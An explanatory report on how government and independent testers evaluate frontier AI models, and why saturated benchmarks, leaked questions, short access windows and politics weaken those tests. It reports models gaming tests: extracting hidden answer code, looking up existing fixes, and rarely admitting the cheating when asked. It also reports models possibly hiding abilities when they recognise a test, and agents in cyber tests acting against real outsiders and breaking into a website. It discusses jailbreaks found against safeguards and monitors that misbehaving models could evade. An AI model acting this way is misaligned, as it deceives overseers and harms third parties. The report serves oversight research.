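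In November, Anthropic went further and relied on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company determined that it had met a newer version of this threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

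A forecast can give a developer more time than any test, which helps if safeguards take months to build. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could forecast slower progress.

### GPT-5.5 and the retest that did not happen

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, although AISI had found it about as good at cyberattacks as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. To make the public release acceptable, OpenAI relied on safeguards meant to block worrying hacking requests from everyone except people it had vetted.

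AISI also tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI policy. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal one works across many requests.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards and says it addressed the problem. It also says that in red-teaming campaigns it ran with outside testers, the safeguards it launched with stopped every confirmed jailbreak that could have enabled serious hacking. But AISI could not run the tests properly or verify how well the final configuration worked.

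OpenAI's account may well be right. The company had a specific weakness to repair, and it used outside testers to check the result. Transformer also notes that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. But blocking every verified jailbreak shows only that the ones already found no longer worked. Attackers will try others, so the campaigns' value depends on how hard the testers searched for new jailbreaks.

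A better retest would have given AISI's experts the final configuration and more time than they had needed before. Suppose such a team would find a universal jailbreak in the old safeguards every six hours on average, with the same chance of success each hour. The team would then have an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of finding none in 18 hours. If it had found none in the new safeguards in that time, that would have been fairly good evidence that they were harder to beat. This is only a rough guide, because the six-hour average is based on a single discovery.

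OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until AISI had finished testing. Disclosure rules might not reveal that testing was incomplete. California requires a developer to state how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but a developer could truthfully say that a government institute had tested its safeguards even if the institute had never successfully tested the version that customers received.

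Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that developers should not make the final decision about such releases. The case supports a narrower rule at least as well: if an outside tester breaks a safeguard and the developer changes it, the same tester should get to try the new version before release. That would probably take days rather than months, because the tester already knows the system and where to start.

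Automation may make some of these retests cheaper. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or exceed what all participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, could find together. Anthropic compared the two using bounties from April to September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October.

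A developer with such a system could test every classifier update overnight. But Anthropic made the comparison itself. The comparison also concerned biological weapons, so it isn't evidence about safeguards against hacking. An automated attacker may miss the same tricks as the classifier if the developer trained both on similar examples. Outside human testers would still need to try the safeguards occasionally, and the developer could add any new tricks they found to the automated test.

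## Tests that stop measuring as models improve, and their replacements

Repeating a test on a new model only helps if the test can still measure that model. The model may get nearly everything right, cheat, remember the answers from its training, or behave differently because it recognises the test. Testers still get a score in all these cases, but it no longer means what it did for older models.

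### When a model outgrows the test

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench and 66% of CyberGym, two hacking benchmarks. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

Part of the problem was that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each Cybench challenge and counted a single success as a pass. A model that solves a challenge on only 15% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 30, so it will almost always get the same score as a model that solves it every time. Scoring by success rate would have kept Cybench useful for longer. But it wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic's internal testing had found signs of hacking abilities that neither benchmark captured.

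Opus 4.6 also roughly reached the cutoff scores on Anthropic's tests for automated AI research. Below those scores, the company could easily rule out that a model had reached its next threshold, which is being able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 of them. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this work, even with the better tools they expected soon.

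The survey was weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest available answer to the main question was a less than 50% chance within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one never directly gave the lower answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them. Still, following up only on the worrying answers can only correct mistakes that made the risk look too high.

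METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

### Longer tasks and open-ended ranges

The obvious remedy for saturation is a harder test. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for the best models considerably more precise. But only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and the larger suite could reliably measure the best models for just over three months. In May, METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI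 Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If p is its success rate on tasks of length t, its time horizon H is:

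H = t · p / (1 − p)

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 12 hours |
| 75% | 24 hours |
| 90% | 72 hours |
| 97% | about 260 hours |

When a model already succeeds on most tasks, a few more successes can add days to its estimated time horizon. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) tried one correction for this and found that it might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

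A harder cyber range may not stay useful for long either, since the Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. A range would stay useful longer if testers recorded not only whether the model reached the target but also how much each attack cost and how many alarms it set off, because these numbers could keep improving after the success rate reached 100%.

Such open-ended tests are harder to contain because they give a model more ways to do something the testers didn't intend. AISI learned in July 2026 that agents in its internet-connected tests had acted against outsiders, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its systems through Tor, an anonymity network.

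### When a model cheats

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. To see how they differ, suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly in three attempts, cheating successfully in four and failing in three.

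| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first, while counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

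METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This approach is reasonable for an ordinary model but poor for detecting a capability shock, because someone who uses the trend to interpret an unclear result will tend to conclude that the model is on trend.

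When a model cheats on a task, a better response is to close the loophole and run the task again. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, did this with SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, he used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

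If Cursor had counted the looked-up answers as failures, the score would have been about 32%. So Opus 4.8 could probably solve many of the tasks on which it had cheated. This shows how badly the standard way of counting cheating can underestimate a model, but we can't use it to infer Sol's true time horizon, because METR's long tasks are different.

Cheating can also make progress look faster than it is. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 under the usual conditions but only 6 points higher under the strict ones. The gap shrank because Opus 4.6 had hardly benefited from the loopholes. Cursor competes with other developers of coding models, but its own model's score fell more than Opus 4.8's on SWE-bench Pro, so Jain had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

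A developer can mistake cheating for a sudden gain in capability. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes how the score of one of its models on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, enough to put it first on the leaderboard. Staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that it was retrieving solutions from the projects' history. Comparing several benchmarks is an easy first check on any sudden improvement, although a real improvement can also be confined to one skill.

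### Transcripts and sealed graders

Testers can find much of the cheating by reading transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. Testers can't rely on the model to confess. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cyber tests tried to cheat and, when asked afterwards, described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so the problem isn't specific to METR's tasks.

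The rate of cheating depends on the setup as well as the model. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests agents in ten categories of work, found that the wording of the task, the agent's permissions, the grader and the harness all affected its measurements. A developer that reports less cheating may have trained a more honest model or just written clearer instructions.

Sealed graders prevent some cheating instead of catching it later. The agent works in one environment, and a separate program that it can't access holds the correct answers and assigns the score. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, attacked such a system with agents that could read its grading code but not the answers. The system rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the others were accepted because of a flaw in the sealed grader. Most were accepted because the original tasks had weak tests,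 which sealing doesn't fix.

Cutting off the internet makes a hacking test less realistic, so testers could run it with and without internet access and report the scores separately, provided they can contain the version with access.

### Leaked and faulty questions

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used test of AI programming, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The benchmark contains 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether it works. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers independently reviewed each problem.

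Of the 138 coding problems reviewed, 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected correct fixes. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. Models were approaching this limit, so the small rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, could easily have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. This kind of error is more dangerous for safety testing because it hides ability.

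Leaked answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the original fix may know a function name that the instructions leave out, so a leak can help most on the faulty questions.

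OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of them broken, while human engineers found 34.1%. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would therefore have scored 66% to 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the best score came from broken tasks. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

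OpenAI now wants more tests that experts write specifically for AI and keep private. METR already protects its private tasks when it tests an open-weight model on someone else's servers, by requiring a provider that won't retain the data.

Private test questions can still leak slowly, and outsiders can't check them for faults. Testers could replace a third of the questions every few months and publish the retired ones for others to inspect. Comparing scores on the old and new questions would also help them detect leaks. Suppose an older model scores 60% on both sets, while a new model scores 85% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. If there are enough questions to make chance an unlikely explanation, the new model has probably seen some of the old ones.

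There is less evidence for this remedy than for sealing a test environment. SWE-bench Pro could provide some. According to the software vendor Verdent, it has 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones in addition to its public set. If the three sets are equally difficult and sound, comparing scores across them would show how much making questions public inflates scores.

### What makes an AI-written test trustworthy

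Rotating tests requires a steady supply of new questions, and AI could write many of them. It can already adapt existing tests well. Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 202 programming tasks to their sealed system. The agents succeeded with 180, and the converted graders agreed with the originals on 98.7% of attempts. But this shows only that the converted tests are about as good as the originals. If an original test wrongly rejects a correct answer, a perfect conversion will reject it too.

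A completely new test has no original to compare it with. At a minimum, testers should check that a known solution passes and that doing nothing fails. Every problem in SWE-bench was supposed to meet that standard, but many were still faulty. Testers should also write correct solutions that take different approaches and check that they all pass, then write some nearly correct ones and check that they fail. A person who has seen only the instructions should be able to solve the task, or at least agree that the solution follows from them. Someone should also try to pass the test without solving the task.

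Evaluators then need to check the whole set against models whose abilities are well known. If a much weaker model scores higher than a stronger one, the questions may have leaked or may measure something else.

AI can help check tests but shouldn't do it alone. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the label human engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review gave it to 4.1%. A safety test with this fault could give a model credit for an attack that wouldn't work. The fault would be worse in a test of safeguards, because it could pass a classifier that doesn't work.

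Letting a model build or repair its own tests is also risky. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations and analyse the results, partly because staff were short of time. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could have influenced its own assessment, though it found no evidence of such goals. Where possible, a different model should do this work, and people should review any change that could affect a score.

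### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic tried to measure how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. It suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 associated with this awareness and repeated its automated behaviour audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the system card as quoted by Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Most other results changed little.

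One plausible explanation is that the model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, in which case the ordinary audits made it look safer than it is. Another is that checking for a test is part of how it recognises suspicious requests, so suppressing that check would also make it worse at spotting real misuse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the cautious choice is to report both results and plan for the worse one.

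Counting how often a model mentions that it is in a test is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests. AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor did, but was better at recognising tests when asked. Testers can make their scenarios more like ordinary work and compare the results with monitoring of real use. If a model misbehaves much more in real use than in the tests, the tests are missing something.

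A model that recognises a test might also hide its abilities. Anthropic had another Claude model look for signs of this in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit case. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, this puts the rate of explicit cases below about 0.3%, provided the review would have caught them. Anthropic admits the review could easily have missed subtle underperformance that the model never mentioned in its reasoning.

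Fewer visible problems can therefore be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Forecasting a score before the test

Forecasts can help when a test can barely measure further improvement, or when a developer needs to prepare safeguards before a model is finished. Their past accuracy is hard to judge because the measurements are so imprecise.

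*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At the seven-month rate, a model released in mid-November should have reached a little over three hours. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the forecast was about a fifth too high. However, METR's interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so a forecast of no progress since GPT-5 would also have fitted.

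The choice of trend matters more when forecasting further ahead. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its tracker in April 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 7 hours after fourteen months, and doubling every four months would bring it to about 21. GPT-5.6 Sol, measured fourteen months after o3, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure. The interval was 5 to 40 hours, which includes both predictions. METR also changed its tasks in between, which makes the comparison less reliable. A developer can't tell from this result whether it should prepare for the faster trend.

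Earlier checkpoints of the same model are an imperfect guide to its final scores because they can have different strengths. When Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, some did better on chemical and biological tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic used the highest score from any of them in its assessment. This is sensible for safety, but a good forecast of the final model's scores could be lower than the figures Anthropic used.

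Before each major test, developers should write down a predicted score and its uncertainty, then publish how far off the prediction was. This would build a record of how far ahead they can forecast accurately. A surprising score would give them a reason to check for leaked test questions, cheating or a broken harness before concluding that the model's ability had risen sharply.

### From weak models to working safeguards

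Until recently, developers could argue that a model was safe because it was too weak to do serious harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicting that these "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards would stop a model from causing harm.

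His prediction was mostly right about hacking. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that in February 2026, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its "High" threshold for hacking ability, but couldn't rule it out and added the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Inability arguments lasted longer for biological weapons. In a trial with biology experts, Opus 4.6 helped people slightly less than the previous model and still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. Anthropic used this to argue that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological weapons, though it found the case less clear than it would have liked.

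Some arguments combine both approaches. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 claimed that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason secretly would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult while Anthropic's security and monitoring were in place. Such an argument can fail if the model improves or the monitoring gets worse, so Anthropic has to test both.

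A simple calculation shows why safeguards need more frequent testing once a model is capable. Suppose people attempt N attacks with a model, a share m get past its safeguards, and the model completes a share a of those. The expected number of successful attacks is:

N · m · a

The table uses 1,000 attempts.

| Situation | Get past the safeguards | Model completes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
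| Weak model, no safeguards | 100% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Capable model, good safeguards | 1% | 60% | 6 |
| Model improves further | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| New jailbreak spreads | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| Safeguards fail completely | 100% | 60% | 600 |

Safeguards hardly matter for a weak model. But once a model completes 60% of attacks, or six of the ten that get past its safeguards, further improvement can add at most four successful attacks, while a safeguard failure, which a new jailbreak can cause overnight, can add hundreds.

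Developers still need to test capabilities. A better model may be able to attempt more damaging attacks, which the table leaves out, or get better at evading the monitoring. Capability tests also indicate how strong the safeguards have to be.

Researchers have proposed control evaluations for the risk that a model itself tries to cause harm. Evaluators assume that the model will try to defeat its safeguards. Human red teamers suggest ways it could do so, and the test measures whether the model can carry them out. Because evaluators already assume bad intent, the result depends less on how well the model behaves when it detects that it is being watched. The result can still be wrong if the model deliberately performs badly or the red team misses a good strategy.

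Safeguard tests also saturate. Anthropic introduced harder tests for Opus 4.6 because models were scoring close to perfect on the old ones. A fixed list of jailbreaks stops being informative for the same reason, so a retest needs people or automated attackers who keep looking for new ones.

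## Time, access and cost: whether testers can keep up

Outside testers need access to a model, time to study it and money for computing. In July 2026, some said they were running short. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers had only days with a new model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to have. Developers may not have cut their own testing. OpenAI describes the period before GPT-5.6's general release as its most extensive evaluation period yet. But outsiders can do little to check a developer's results if they get the model only a few days before its release.

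### One test from start to finish

A full test cycle has seven stages. Testers get access to the model, set up the tasks, run them, analyse the results and write a report. The developer then fixes any faults, and the testers retest the model.

Testers often get access late. In 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release, according to a copy of METR's account on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. This lets testers start sooner, but they then need to check that their findings still hold for the released version.

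The kind of access matters too. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. Without such a guide, a tester could spend much of a one-week window setting up the harness and still underestimate the model.

Testers can do most of the set-up before they have the model, which helps because set-up can take months. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range. Hard tasks can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said he would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws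 would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean letting a model probe other people's systems.

The runs themselves can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. The table assumes that each run costs that much and takes five hours. It uses the numbers of clean runs, calculated earlier, that testers need to show that a model rarely misbehaves.

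| Clean runs | Upper bound on misbehaviour | Cost | Time, one run at once | Time, ten runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,700 | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 59 | 5% | $9,900 | 12 days | 30 hours |
| 299 | 1% | $50,200 | 62 days | 6 days |

With one week of access, a team limited to one run at a time could not finish 59 runs, while a team that could do ten at once could finish 299. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Raising the cap would help them more than many grants would and cost the developer little. Money matters more when testers want to cover many scenarios, since 59 runs on each of 50 similar networks would cost almost $500,000.

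Testers who save time on analysis risk underestimating the flaws they find. In July 2025, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, the team found a way round those protections that worked about half the time. If the team had reported after its first look, it would probably have called both flaws harmless.

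OpenAI fixed these flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Other fixes are slower. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the fixes involved retraining the model. The two organisations met weekly, so OpenAI could start on one problem while AISI looked for the next. A retrained model then needs to be tested again, which AISI never got to do properly with GPT-5.5.

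Written reviews can take longer than the tests. METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its review of the same section in the August report on 5 November, each two to three months after the report. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 between the August report and METR's review of it.

### Seven weeks at the top

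The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. GPT-4 had held the lead for about a year.

Seven weeks is long enough for a one-week test before release, and for the three weeks a METR employee spent looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, but not for METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal research, which took 11 weeks.

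This comparison is only a rough guide. People still use a model after it loses first place, so a result that arrives after 11 weeks can still help them. Whether the result comes too late for safety depends on how close the model was to a threshold and how fast abilities are growing, as in the earlier formula for the longest safe interval. But testers who cover several companies face more releases than the index suggests. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

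More staff would solve part of the problem. If a new leading model appears every seven weeks and a thorough test takes 11, one team will fall further behind with each model, but two teams taking turns can cover them all. Each result will still arrive after 11 weeks, and adding a third team won't shorten that delay. Testers would need earlier access or a faster method.

Funding for more teams is unevenly spread. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times the annual allocation of the US testing centre. AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Few other evaluators can count on donations as large as METR's. Suresh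 Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field still needs a viable business model.

### What governments can obtain

Under the American executive order of June 2026, the government review can last up to 30 days. Officials had earlier considered 90, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days would be more than outside testers usually get, and it leaves some time for a fix and a retest, but it would be too short for an 11-week investigation.

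The review is voluntary, but Mondaq expects it to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks scrutiny on national security grounds and damage to its reputation. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden already advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

The government has also used compulsion outside the order. In June, it placed temporary export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that essentially barred foreign users from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The advocacy group ARI claims more broadly, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI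 is right, developers have a reason to cooperate with voluntary testing, since the government might otherwise block their releases, but testers could not tell them what result would be good enough.

Events in September showed how much Britain's AISI depends on others' permission for access to new models. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1 became the first Anthropic model to launch without AISI receiving it beforehand. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

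A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials may have finished with Astra by then, or they may not have applied the policy consistently.

In October the White House reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

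Even a temporary queue can do harm. If American officials used their full 30 days and AISI could start only afterwards, 19 days of a seven-week lead would remain. The developer might also release the model on day 31, leaving AISI to test a product already on sale. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, and they would learn more if they agreed beforehand to examine different risks.

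In May, the American centre announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). White House officials told it to take the announcement down. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

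The White House said October's plan to bring in three of the centre's senior officials was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to Reuters, the three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. This could well make decisions faster, since the people who test a model would sit near the people who decide what to do about it. But other researchers can't repeat, correct or build on unpublished tests, so several teams may spend their few days with a model on the same questions.

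The European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models since August 2026, so it doesn't need an invitation. But it also needs people who know how to test a model, and if it appoints outside experts, it will probably have to recruit from the same few organisations that developers and other governments already use.

### When the test is the hazard

In July 2026, testers learned that testing a model could harm outsiders. In AISI's internet-connected tests, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). In a separate evaluation by Irregular, OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website.

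These incidents happened at a government institute and a specialist security company, so sending risky tests to outside experts does not remove the danger. Anthropic found three similar cases in its own records and announced in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Halting the tests was sensible while nobody knew how many environments had the same fault, but it stopped outsiders from measuring the hacking ability that had just caused the trouble. If that ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 15% during a four-week halt. A developer then has to either delay its next release or go ahead with less outside evidence. The risk is greatest if the halt coincides with a capability shock, which makes both existing containment less reliable and earlier results less useful.

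Better containment will take money and time, which small organisations will find hardest to spare. Testers also have to protect the access developers give them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A thief who reached an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have something much more valuable, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about whom they trust, though that reason is also convenient for them.

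Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. The July incidents support his argument, since they all happened during evaluations. But outsiders can't follow a training run if their only access is a capped connection they receive a week before launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

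An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who has standing access inside an AI company and sees models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to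 colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms.

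| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
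| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six is to spend four months inside OpenAI, more than twice as long as the typical model stays at the top of the index. The team will see selected models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI may redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

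Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose well, but he argues that they fall far short of Altman's pledge because the projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That criticism seems fair. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what both companies promised. OpenAI may still extend its own, and has already discussed an eight-week follow-up with Transluce for early 2027.

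Some evidence suggests that testers working inside a company find problems that an ordinary pre-release evaluation would miss. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely learned to hide its misbehaviour from the monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems.
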